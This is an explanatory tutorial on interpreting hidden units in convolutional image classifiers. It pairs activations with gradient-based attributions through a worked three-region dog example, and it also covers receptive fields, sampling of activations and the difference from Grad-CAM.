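# Explaining which image regions drive a hidden unit in a convolutional network by pairing activations with attributions

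## Hidden units, activations and attributions

A convolutional neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one score for each class, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fireboat". It has a stack of hidden layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer computes many numbers from the layer before it. Nobody chooses what these hidden numbers represent. They are a by-product of training, which adjusts the network's weights until the final scores are mostly right. Some of them still track things a person would recognise. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for floppy ears inside the image classifier GoogLeNet and shows that it contributes to the "Labrador retriever" score.

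A claim about what a hidden unit responds to needs evidence from actual images. The evidence should show which part of an image raised the unit's output and whether that output affected the classification. One way to collect it is to record the output, called an activation, together with attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the image or the network contributed to a chosen result.

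### A layer's output as a block

A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters, each a fixed pattern of weights, at every position of a grid. The output is a block of numbers whose height and width correspond to positions in the image and whose depth corresponds to the filters. In the classifiers that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the last convolutional layer produces a 13 × 13 × 256 block, or 43,264 numbers per image.

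In a layer with 256 filters and 13 × 13 spatial positions, a channel is the 13 × 13 grid of outputs from one filter, such as filter 76. Each position has 256 outputs, one from each filter. A unit is one channel at one position, and its activation is a single number. The units in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which patch of the previous layer they take as input.

(The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Zhou and colleagues call a whole channel a "unit", other researchers write "filter" or "feature map" for the same thing, and "neuron" can mean either the channel or the single cell.)

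### From pixels to activations and scores

Suppose an image is a single row of pixels, and a filter has weights −1, 2, −1 and a bias (a constant the layer adds) of −2. On the pixels 0, 4, 1, the filter gives 0 + 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. On the pixels 4, 1, 0, it gives −4 + 2 − 0 − 2 = −4. These values are called pre-activations. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two activations are 5 and 0.

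Many networks also apply max pooling between convolutions, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. For example, out of 5, 0, 0, 2 it keeps the 5. Pooling shrinks the grid. In the network above, it reduces the last block from 13 × 13 positions to 6 × 6.

A logit is the network's raw score for a class, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second logit rises to 2, the first class's probability drops to 0.5 even though its logit has not changed. This is a good reason to explain logits rather than probabilities.

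The gradient of a unit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. For the filter above on the pixels 0, 4, 1, the gradient is 2 for the middle pixel and −1 for each neighbour, so raising the middle pixel from 4 to 4.1 raises the activation from 5 to 5.2. On the pixels 4, 1, 0, the gradient is zero for every pixel because the pre-activation is well below zero and no small change can make it positive. In a deep network, gradients are computed by backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, do this by placing a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 at every other unit in its layer, then propagating backwards to the pixels. A gradient describes only small changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting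 a whole patch.

### The receptive field

A unit in the first layer depends on a few pixels. A unit in the next layer depends on several first-layer units, and so on a wider patch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the receptive field of a value as all the elements in earlier layers that may affect it. Measured on the image, it is the set of pixels that could change the unit at all. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

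$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter (or pooling window) in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of steps the filter moves between one position and the next. Two layers of 3-pixel filters with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. Strides above 1 multiply the contribution of every later layer, so the field grows fast.

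For a network of the VGG family, *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists receptive fields 3 pixels wide at the first convolution, 40 at the seventh and 196 at the last. Adjacent units in that last layer have fields only 16 pixels apart, so they share 180 of their 196 columns of pixels. Later designs have wider fields. Araujo and colleagues compute a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, whose usual input is 224 pixels wide, so every unit in its final block can in principle depend on every pixel.

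In practice, a unit depends very unevenly on the pixels in its receptive field, because central pixels reach it through many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo and colleagues prove that in simplified networks, a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian. They also prove that in these networks the region with non-negligible influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Zhou and colleagues had earlier measured the difference between the two fields by taking the images that activated a channel most strongly, covering each with an 11 × 11 patch at about 5,000 locations, and recording how much the activation changed. After the last pooling layer, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide and the measured field was about 70 to 72.

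Both results are averages over many images, so they give a decent guess about where the evidence for a unit usually lies, but that guess may be wrong for a particular image.

### Attribution, and three separate questions

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give the usual definition of an attribution. For a network computing a function $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, it is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. In the familiar case, the contributing parts $x_i$ are pixels and the target $F(x)$ is a class score. The target can also be the activation of a hidden unit, and the parts can themselves be hidden units, so interpreting an attribution requires knowing both.

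The definition also doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and attribution methods define it differently. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that no method is clearly right and suspect that all the current ones are somewhat wrong.

With targets and parts to choose from, three questions about a unit come apart, and each has its own object.

| Question | Object | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the unit fire? | Activation heatmap | The channel's activations, laid out on the layer's own grid |
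| What in the image made it fire? | Unit map | An attribution over pixels (or over an earlier layer) with the unit's activation as target |
| What did its firing do to a class score? | Class attribution | A signed number for each unit and each class, with the class logit as target |

The usual saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered for a class. Its target is the logit, and it combines the influence of every unit in the network, so it belongs in none of these rows.

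The channel with the strongest response does not always respond to the part of the image that decides the class. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and tracked both the total activity of the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. Covering a Pomeranian's face lowered both. For a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest channel responded to human faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. These examples show that a strong response is a poor guide to importance, though they are only three hand-picked images. The experiment also does not isolate the text channel's effect on the score, because covering part of an image changes many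 channels together.

Dhamdhere and colleagues measured the mismatch more directly. A ReLU activation is never negative, but the unit can raise or lower a class's score depending on the weights that follow it. For example, two units with activation 3, feeding a logit through weights of 2 and −2, contribute 6 and −6. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they switched off influential channels of a GoogLeNet-type network one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. The size of the activation had a correlation of 0.07 with that fall, while activation multiplied by gradient, the simplest form of class attribution, had a correlation of 0.92. Removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, so the test somewhat inflates the 0.92, though not the 0.07.

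Attributions also differ from class to class, so an activation's importance has to be stated for a particular class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter and colleagues, a group of window-like activations in the middle of the network contributes strongly to "fireboat" and even more strongly to "streetcar".

### Why an enlarged heatmap is not an attribution

The most common visual explanation of a channel is its activation heatmap, enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it in colour. For a final block of 7 × 7 positions, the heatmap has only 49 values for some 50,000 pixels, although the overlay appears to show pixel-level detail. Any smooth shading between those values is probably an artefact of the enlargement, as *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out. The coarseness can also mislead readers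 about the size of the region. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) observes that enlarged maps from high layers make the network seem to concentrate on a larger region than more precise methods indicate.

Enlarging an activation map places each activation at its unit's position on the grid, but the evidence for that activation may lie anywhere in the unit's receptive field. A sharper map would have the same problem. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about prototype networks, which are classifiers that compare the list of numbers at each position with a set of learned examples. The comparison produces a similarity map, which is much like a channel, and the standard display draws a box around the top 5 per cent of the enlarged map. In most of the architectures used in earlier work, however, the receptive field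 at that layer was the entire image, and the smallest average field cited in the paper covered about 70 per cent of it.

Pixels outside the box could therefore matter, and Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. On photographs of birds, they drew the box around the top 10 per cent of the map, froze every pixel inside it, and let an algorithm search for small changes outside it that would lower the peak activation. In ProtoPNet, the original prototype network, the peak fell by 23.7 per cent on average, and classification accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. In TesNet, a variant with the same underlying network, the peak fell by only 3.4 per cent. When ProtoPNet was rebuilt on a VGG network, its peak fell by 7.0 per cent, a smaller drop that Sacha, Jura and colleagues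 attribute to the narrower receptive field.

These numbers need careful interpretation, because a search for the most damaging change finds dependence that ordinary variation in the background might never reveal, and because a prototype similarity is not quite an ordinary channel. Still, the range from 3.4 to 23.7 per cent shows that the heatmap approximates the evidence tolerably well in some networks and badly in others, even though the heatmaps look alike.

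Carmichael and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that attribution inside a receptive field cannot be verified, so a picture should mark the whole field. To make such pictures useful, they build networks with deliberately small fields. For an existing network like ResNet-50, following their advice would mean marking the entire photograph. A unit map is riskier because it estimates which pixels within the field drove the unit, and it should be trusted only if changing those pixels changes the unit's activation.

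### Where the approach came from

Early attempts to interpret hidden units searched for a synthetic image that would activate a unit as strongly as possible, which doesn't show what activated it in a given photograph. Zeiler and Fergus projected activations from real images back to pixels, showing the structures that had stimulated a channel. A year later, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) described a simpler alternative in *Striving for Simplicity*, which was to compute the gradient of a single unit's activation with respect to the image. In 2018, Olah and colleagues made attribution to hidden layers a tool for browsing a network. They computed how much each position and each channel contributed to the class scores, and let the reader view a channel's heatmap alongside. Carter and colleagues then worked at a larger scale, running one million ImageNet photographs through a network,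 keeping the activation vector at one random position in each, and pairing each vector with its estimated effect on every class logit. Their atlas displays synthetic images made from averaged activations, so it relates activations to classes in aggregate but doesn't trace any single activation back to a region of its source photograph.

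## The procedure on a three-region example

Tracing an activation back to image regions takes only multiplication and addition if the network is small enough. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and an earlier layer has reduced it to three numbers: 2 for an ear in the region around the head, 1 for fur in the region of the body, and 3 for grass in the region below. The next layer has two units, $u$ and $v$, which feed a dog logit and a cat logit:

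$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,\text{ear} + 0.5\,\text{fur} - 1\,\text{grass} + 1) \\
v &= \mathrm{ReLU}(4\,\text{fur}) \\
\text{dog} &= 2u + v \\
\text{cat} &= -u
\end{aligned}
$$

The pre-activation of $u$ is 3 + 0.5 − 3 + 1 = 1.5, so $u$ = 1.5. The other unit, $v$, is 4. The dog logit is 3 + 4 = 7, and the cat logit is −1.5.

The layer in this example has one named feature per region, unlike a real layer, so an attribution to a feature is also an attribution to that region.

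### Gradient times activation

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, every attribution comes from one rule: multiply an activation by the rate at which the target rises as that activation rises. In symbols,

$$a_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_i}$$

where $T$ is the target, $h_i$ is the value of one contributing part, and $a_i$ is that part's attribution. When the parts are pixels, the usual name is "gradient times input".

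The rule is exact for a linear target. If $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient for $x_i$ is $w_i$, so the attribution $w_ix_i$ is that part's term in the sum, as Hamblin, Saha and colleagues observe in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024). For other targets, the attribution is a first-order estimate of how far the target would fall if the part were set to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues describe in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). "First-order" means that the estimate assumes the gradient stays constant as the part goes to zero.

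The gradient alone measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, rather than how much the input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, 100,000 dollars that grows by a factor of 1.05 and 1,000 dollars that grows tenfold. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the smaller investment. But the larger one accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, which becomes clear only when each gradient is multiplied by the amount invested.

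Applying the rule to $u$ with the dog logit as the target gives the unit's class attribution for dog. The dog logit rises by 2 when $u$ rises by 1, so this attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. For the cat logit, it is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The second unit, $v$, contributes 4 to the dog logit and nothing to the cat logit, and the two dog contributions add up to the full dog logit, 3 + 4 = 7. These figures are exact because both logits are linear in $u$ and $v$, so switching $u$ off would lower the dog logit from 7 to 4. In a deep network, more ReLUs and pooling steps lie between a unit and the logits, so the raw gradient often needs correcting.

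### What raised the unit

To locate the evidence for $u$ in the photograph, we compute attributions for $u$ itself instead of the dog logit. The ReLU passes its input through unchanged here, so the gradients of $u$ are its weights: 1.5 for ear, 0.5 for fur and −1 for grass. Multiplying each gradient by its feature gives the unit map, which is 3 for ear, 0.5 for fur and −3 for grass. The ear raised $u$, the grass lowered it by the same amount, and the fur had little effect.

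These three values add up to 0.5, and the bias supplies the remaining 1 of $u = 1.5$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that, in general, the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient. With the bias terms included, the attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the value they are supposed to explain.

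The three regions together account only for the rise in $u$ from 1 to 1.5, because the bias would keep $u$ at 1 even on an input of all zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining an output from explaining its change from a reference input. Biases can be easy to overlook. Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages in batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, as implicit biases, and found that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. A unit map that seems to sum to much less than the activation may just be missing those terms.

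The small total also hides large opposing contributions, since the positive values add up to 3.5 and the negative ones to −3. Hamblin and colleagues keep the two sums separate and call an image "maximally tense" for a feature when both are large. Showing only absolute values would make the ear and the grass appear to activate $u$ equally, and dropping negative values would leave out the grass.

### The logit map and the conditional map

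The three regions get different values when the target is the dog logit. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient between two units as a sum over all paths connecting them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and ReLU slopes. Fur reaches the dog logit along two paths. The path through $u$ contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the path through $v$ contributes 4 × 1 = 4, so the gradient is 5. Ear and grass reach it only through $u$, with gradients of 3 and −2. Multiplying the gradients by the features gives the dog logit map: 6 for ear, 5 for fur and −6 for grass.

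A conditional map keeps only the paths that pass through a chosen unit or channel. For $u$, the map gives 6 for ear, 1 for fur and −6 for grass.

| Map | Target | Ear | Fur | Grass | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit map of $u$ | $u$ | 3 | 0.5 | −3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Logit map | Dog logit, all paths | 6 | 5 | −6 | 2 | 7 |
| Conditional map | Dog logit, through $u$ only | 6 | 1 | −6 | 2 | 3 |

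The conditional map's total of 3 is the class attribution of $u$, now spread over the regions and the bias.

The easiest mistake with these maps is to use the logit map to explain the unit. In the logit map, fur has a value of 5 and the ear has 6. Someone who knows that $u$ fired on this photograph and supports the dog class could look at an ordinary saliency map for "dog" and conclude that $u$ detects fur. But 4 of fur's 5 comes through $v$, and in the unit map fur has only one sixth of the ear's value. The logit map correctly shows that fur matters a great deal to the dog logit, but fur would still have a value of 4 there even if $u$ had no connection to it.

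Logit maps of real networks mix far more paths than this example. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate the paths by masking all but the chosen channels of a layer during the backward pass. In one photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. The maps made with masking separated channels for red spots and black eyes, located at the head, from channels for dots on the torso, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction. The researchers named the channels by interpreting example images, so the names are less certain than the separation. Their method passes back a quantity called relevance instead of a gradient, but Ancona and colleagues prove that a standard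 version of relevance propagation gives the same attributions as gradient times input if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

For a single unit, the conditional map is the unit map multiplied by the gradient of the logit with respect to that unit. That gradient is 2 for dog, so every value doubles. For cat it is −1, so the values become −3 for ear, −0.5 for fur and 3 for grass. The value for grass is positive because grass lowers $u$ and the cat logit falls as $u$ rises, so it doesn't mean that the network treats grass as a sign of a cat.

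For a whole channel, the conditional map can differ in shape from the unit maps because each position has its own gradient to the logit. If a channel fires on two ears but only one of those positions affects the dog logit, the conditional map through the channel shows one ear, while the unit maps for the two positions show both. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both kinds of map on a network that reads DNA sequences. The conditional map starts from the output for one cell type and passes only through the chosen channel. The other map starts from the channel's own activation, so nothing later in the network can affect it. This makes it the map to use for finding what the channel detects regardless of cell type.

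### Setting each region to zero

All of these values are estimates from gradients. In a network this small, we can check them directly by setting one feature to zero, recomputing everything and comparing.

| Feature set to zero | Pre-activation of $u$ | $u$ | Change in $u$ | Change expected from the unit map | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | – | 7 |
| Ear | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | 4 |
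| Fur | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Grass | 4.5 | 4.5 | +3 | +3 | 13 |

Removing the fur lowers the dog logit by 5 but lowers $u$ by only 0.5, so $u$ is not a fur detector. Removing the fur and removing the grass each change $u$ by the amount the unit map implies.

Removing the ear lowers the pre-activation by 3, as expected, but the ReLU clips the result at zero, so $u$ falls by only 1.5. It reaches zero as soon as the ear feature drops from 2 to 1, and lowering the feature further does not change $u$. The dog logit falls by 3 instead of the 6 in the conditional map, because the ear affects that logit only through $u$, which contributed only 3 to it.

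Because of this clipping, removing a region can't lower a unit by more than its current activation. If a region's positive value in a unit map exceeds that activation, as the ear's 3 exceeds 1.5, removing the region will have a smaller effect than the map implies. Also recording the pre-activation resolves the discrepancy in this example, but it helps less in a deep network because earlier ReLUs clip values too.

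Averaging gradients does not correct the ear's value either. Dhamdhere and colleagues define conductance, which averages the gradient through a hidden unit over inputs between a blank baseline input and the actual image. If all three features grow in proportion from zero to their values in the photograph, the pre-activation of $u$ rises from 1 to 1.5 and stays positive throughout. The gradients are therefore the same at every point, and the conductance through $u$ is again 6, 1 and −6.

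Reporting the measured changes instead of the gradient-based map has its own problem, because the effects of single removals don't add up to the effect of removing several regions together. The first two single removals lower $u$ by 1.5 and 0.5, and the third raises it by 3. Their sum predicts that removing all three regions would raise $u$ by 1, but doing so actually lowers it by 0.5, from 1.5 to the bias of 1. The unit map gets this case right, and it also correctly predicts that removing ear and grass together leaves $u$ unchanged. Ancona and colleagues show that the trade-off is general. For the five methods they compare, which include gradient times input and single removals, the attributions match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features. It is therefore sensible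 to report the unit map together with the removals that matter to the claim. On real photographs, blanking out a region can also introduce patterns that affect the network.

### An image with no grass

Now suppose the same dog is photographed indoors, with ear = 2, fur = 1 and grass = 0. The unit rises to 4.5 and the dog logit to 13. The unit map is 3 for ear, 0.5 for fur and 0 for grass, with 1 from the bias, so it is complete. But it does not show that $u$ is three times as high as on the lawn because the grass is gone. Grass gets zero because its activation is zero, and a region with no connection to $u$ would also get zero.

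Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. The presence of a concept lowers the unit's activation, so its absence leaves the activation higher. They point out that attributions can reveal that a concept inhibits a unit only when the concept is present in the image. The evidence that grass matters to $u$ comes from the lawn photograph, where grass has a value of −3.

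A unit map can also be blank because the unit is inactive. In a photograph with fur = 1, grass = 3 and no ear, the pre-activation of $u$ is −1.5, so every gradient and every value in the map is zero. Yet removing the grass would increase $u$ to 1.5. Shrikumar and colleagues raise the same objection to gradients in general, since a ReLU that isn't firing can still carry information.

### The steps in order

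1. Choose an image, a layer, a channel and a position. Record the unit's activation and its pre-activation.
2. Choose a class, and multiply the activation by the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the unit. This is the class attribution.
3. Make the unit's activation the target, and multiply each earlier feature or pixel by its gradient. This is the unit map. Add the bias terms and check that the total equals the activation.
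4. If the claim involves a class, compute the conditional map by blocking every path that bypasses the unit. Its total, with the bias terms, should equal the class attribution.
5. Use the unit map, not the logit map, to name the regions that raised the unit and the regions that lowered it.
6. Remove those regions, singly and together, and record both the unit and the logit each time.
7. Repeat the process on other images, including some that lack the features with negative values and some on which the unit is silent.

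## Collecting activations and their matched class attributions

To repeat the procedure on many photographs, we need a record for each one. Each record contains an activation sample and a class attribution computed at the same place. The activation sample consists of a unit's value and its image, layer, channel and position. The choice of samples limits what we can learn about a channel from the records. The attribution also needs more care in a real network than in the three-region example.

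### Which images and which positions

A collection of samples can only show how a unit responds to what its images contain, so a channel that responds to handwriting would look almost inactive on a collection of landscapes. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* draws its samples from ImageNet's training photographs to find out what the network had learned to recognise. Carter and colleagues add that the images must come from the same distribution as the ones of interest. However, the network has already fitted its training images, so its class scores may depend on a unit differently there than on new photographs. Held-out images are therefore safer for claims about new photographs.

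The atlas keeps the activations at one random position in each image. Neighbouring units share most of their receptive fields, so ten positions in one photograph usually add less information than one position in each of ten photographs. Keeping one position also saves space. In a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, it means storing 512 numbers per image instead of about 100,000.

Sampling one random position per photograph usually misses small objects. If an ear covers 4 of the 144 positions that remain after removing the border of a 14 × 14 grid, a random draw hits it, on average, in one of every 36 photographs that contain it. A single position also can't show whether the channel fired elsewhere in the photograph, so the channel's full heatmap is worth saving for any image that someone will inspect closely.

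Carter and colleagues avoid positions at the edge because of boundary effects. Near the edge, a filter partly covers padding, the zeros added around a layer's input to keep the grid from shrinking, and a unit there may respond to this artificial border. Padding affects positions further inwards in deep layers, so excluding the outermost positions only reduces the problem. Excluding them also means the samples miss anything a channel does only at the border. A common coding mistake is to start the random index at 1 instead of 0, which excludes only the top row and left column.

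The atlas generally uses one million samples, though Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 were often enough. An atlas can work with that many because it averages many similar activations. A study of one channel may need more if the channel rarely fires strongly.

### The strongest activations and the rest of the range

The quickest way to inspect a channel is to sort the images by its activation and look at the top few, but these images may have more than one thing in common. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) studied channel 379 in mixed3b, an early layer of GoogLeNet. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could have mistaken it for a clock detector.

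Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images from the whole range of activations, including negative pre-activations. The strongest activations came from curves in one orientation, and the weakly positive ones came from imperfect curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This gradual change fits a curve detector and would be hard to explain if the channel detected clocks.

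To check the pattern, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation bin, and the labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". The labels separated cleanly along the activation range, although many images that activated the channel had received neither of the first two labels. Cammarata and colleagues then computed attributions for the channel on these images and found that many contained subtle curves the labelling had missed. This correction is useful but slightly one-sided, because the recheck began with images that counted against the curve explanation.

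Sampling equally from every bin makes strong activations look far more common than they are. Channel 379 fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and its positive activations follow a roughly exponential distribution. If the distribution were exactly exponential, fewer than 1 per cent of the positive activations would exceed five times their average. One million random samples would then include about 110,000 in which the channel fires and about 740 above that level. A set of 100,000 samples would include only about 74 above that level, spread across everything that strongly activates the channel.

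Random sampling has the opposite fault of including few strong activations, though these may matter more to later layers than their number suggests. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weight each activation level by its contribution to the expected value, which is the activation multiplied by its frequency. In an exponential distribution, activations above three times the average make up 5 per cent of the firings but 20 per cent of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of channel 379's activation. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. That is plausible given what the attributions showed, but 45 per cent is a large share for such errors to account for.

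Some evidence favours the top of the range. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (*SuperActivators*, 2025) studied transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They measured how closely the activations at each patch aligned with "concept vectors", directions in a layer that stand for things such as "car" or "animal". The scores of patches that showed a concept overlapped heavily with those of patches that didn't, except at the extreme top of the range. On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, a detector based on that top range reached an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The next best method, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, reached 0.69.

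These were directions in transformers rather than single channels in a convolutional network, and the task was to decide whether a known concept was present. High activations can be the best evidence that a concept is present and still describe a channel incompletely. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and if it responds strongly to one and weakly to another, the top images would show only the first.

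A workable design divides the range from zero to the highest recorded activation into ten equal intervals and draws images at random from each, with a separate group for images on which the unit is inactive. Recording how often activations fall in each interval allows the samples to be reweighted later so that averages describe the unit's ordinary behaviour.

### Before or after the ReLU

The average pre-activation of channel 379 is about −200, and nearly nine in ten of its values are zero after the ReLU. A zero could come from a straight line that left the unit just short of firing or from a curve in the wrong orientation that strongly inhibited it. Only the pre-activation distinguishes the two cases, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer it for studying the distribution.

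Pre-activations can also mislead, because values of −10 and −500 look very different in a histogram even though the ReLU turns both into zero and the difference affects no class score. The record should therefore include the values from before and after the ReLU. The class attribution should be paired with the post-ReLU value, since later layers use that one.

### From an activation vector to a class attribution

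At a position $(x, y)$, the activations of all the channels form a vector $h_{x,y}$. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and the atlas both compute the position's attribution to class $c$ as the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the class's logit $z_c$:

$$
A_c(x,y) = h_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{h_{x,y}} z_c = \sum_k h_{k,x,y}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{k,x,y}}
$$

Each term in the sum is the class attribution of one unit, channel $k$ at that position. Adding the terms over channels gives a spatial attribution, which estimates how much each position contributed. Adding them over positions gives a channel attribution, which estimates how much each channel contributed across the image. The example below shows both sums for a layer with two channels and two positions, where each cell multiplies an activation by a gradient.

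| | Position A | Position B | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear channel | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 1 |
| Texture channel | 3 × (−1) = −3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 |
| Position total | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The texture channel has the two largest effects in the table, but they cancel, so its total is zero. Olah and colleagues describe both kinds of sum as extremely lossy. The atlas stores the position totals, which suits a study of whole activation vectors. A study of one channel needs that channel's term at each sampled position, because nobody can recover it from the position total.

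There are two ways to compute the attributions, and which is faster depends on the number of classes. A backward pass from one logit gives the gradient for every unit in the layer, so it suits a study of a few classes. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes at one position, forward-mode differentiation is faster. It uses a block that contains the activations at that position and zeros everywhere else, and computes how quickly each logit changes as the layer moves in that direction. One such computation gives the position's attribution to every class. If the block contains only one channel's activation at that position, the computation gives that single unit's attribution to every class.

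Attributions are worth keeping for more than the top class. In the atlas, one activation that supports "great white shark" has its strongest attributions to kinds of ball, with "baseball" first. Carter and colleagues interpret it as a detector that responds both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Recording only the top class would have listed the activation under "baseball" and left out its part in recognising sharks.

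### Where the attribution is exact

In GoogLeNet's last hidden block, mixed5b, the class attribution needs no approximation. The block has 7 × 7 positions for an image of the usual size. The network averages each channel over these 49 positions and then takes a weighted sum:

$$
z_c = b_c + \sum_k \frac{w_{ck}}{49} \sum_{x,y} h_{k,x,y}
$$

The gradient for channel $k$ is $w_{ck}/49$ at every position and for every image. All the units' attributions therefore add up to the logit minus the bias $b_c$, and setting a unit to zero changes the logit by exactly its attribution.

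In earlier layers, the gradient depends on which later ReLUs are active and which values max pooling selects, so the attribution is only a linear approximation and varies with context. Carter and colleagues found that average attributions in early layers were very small and that the top classes were fairly arbitrary, because a texture on its own gives little information about the class. But an average can be small even when the individual attributions are large. The texture channel in the table above has effects of −3 and 3, which average to zero. For an early layer, the spread of the individual attributions can be more informative than their average.

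### Why the target is a logit

A probability is a bad target when the network is already confident. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability $p$ with respect to an activation $h$ is

$$
\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial h} - \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial h}\right)
$$

If $p$ is 0.999, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001. A unit with an attribution of 3 to the first logit and 0 to the second would have an attribution of only 0.003 to the probability. An average over many photographs would give the most weight to those on which the network was unsure. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses the logits to avoid this saturation.

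Logits can also mislead, because a unit that adds 3 to every logit seems to support every class but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unit's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. To explain why the network scored "Labrador retriever" above "tiger cat", it is simpler to subtract the "tiger cat" attribution from the "Labrador retriever" attribution. The difference estimates the unit's effect on the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.

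### The difference from Grad-CAM

The best-known method of this kind is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It sends the gradient of a class score back to the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map of the regions that matter for the class. It first averages each channel's gradient over all $N$ positions and then uses that average as the channel's weight everywhere:

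$$
\alpha_{k}^{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{k,x,y}}, \qquad
G_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, h_{k,x,y}\Big)
$$

The class attribution of a position uses the gradient at that position instead, which can reverse the order of the positions. In the two-position table, the average gradient is 0 for the ear channel and 1 for the texture channel. Grad-CAM therefore gives position A a value of 3 and position B a value of 1, while the position totals are −1 and 2. Averaging removes some noise from the gradients but assumes that a channel affects the class in the same way wherever it fires. This assumption holds in mixed5b, where each channel's gradient is the same at every position, so the only difference there is that Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative values.

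Grad-CAM's sum over channels is a larger problem than its averaging for claims about a hidden unit. The map combines every channel in the layer, so a region could be bright even if the channel under study contributed nothing to it.

### Noise from max pooling

Max pooling makes gradients in earlier layers noisy because it passes the whole gradient to the largest value in each window. Suppose a window contains the activations 5, 4, 0 and 1, and the gradient of a logit with respect to the pooled value is 1. The 5 gets an attribution of 5 and the other three get none. If the 4 rose to 5.1, it would get the entire attribution and the 5 would get none, although the pooled value would barely change.

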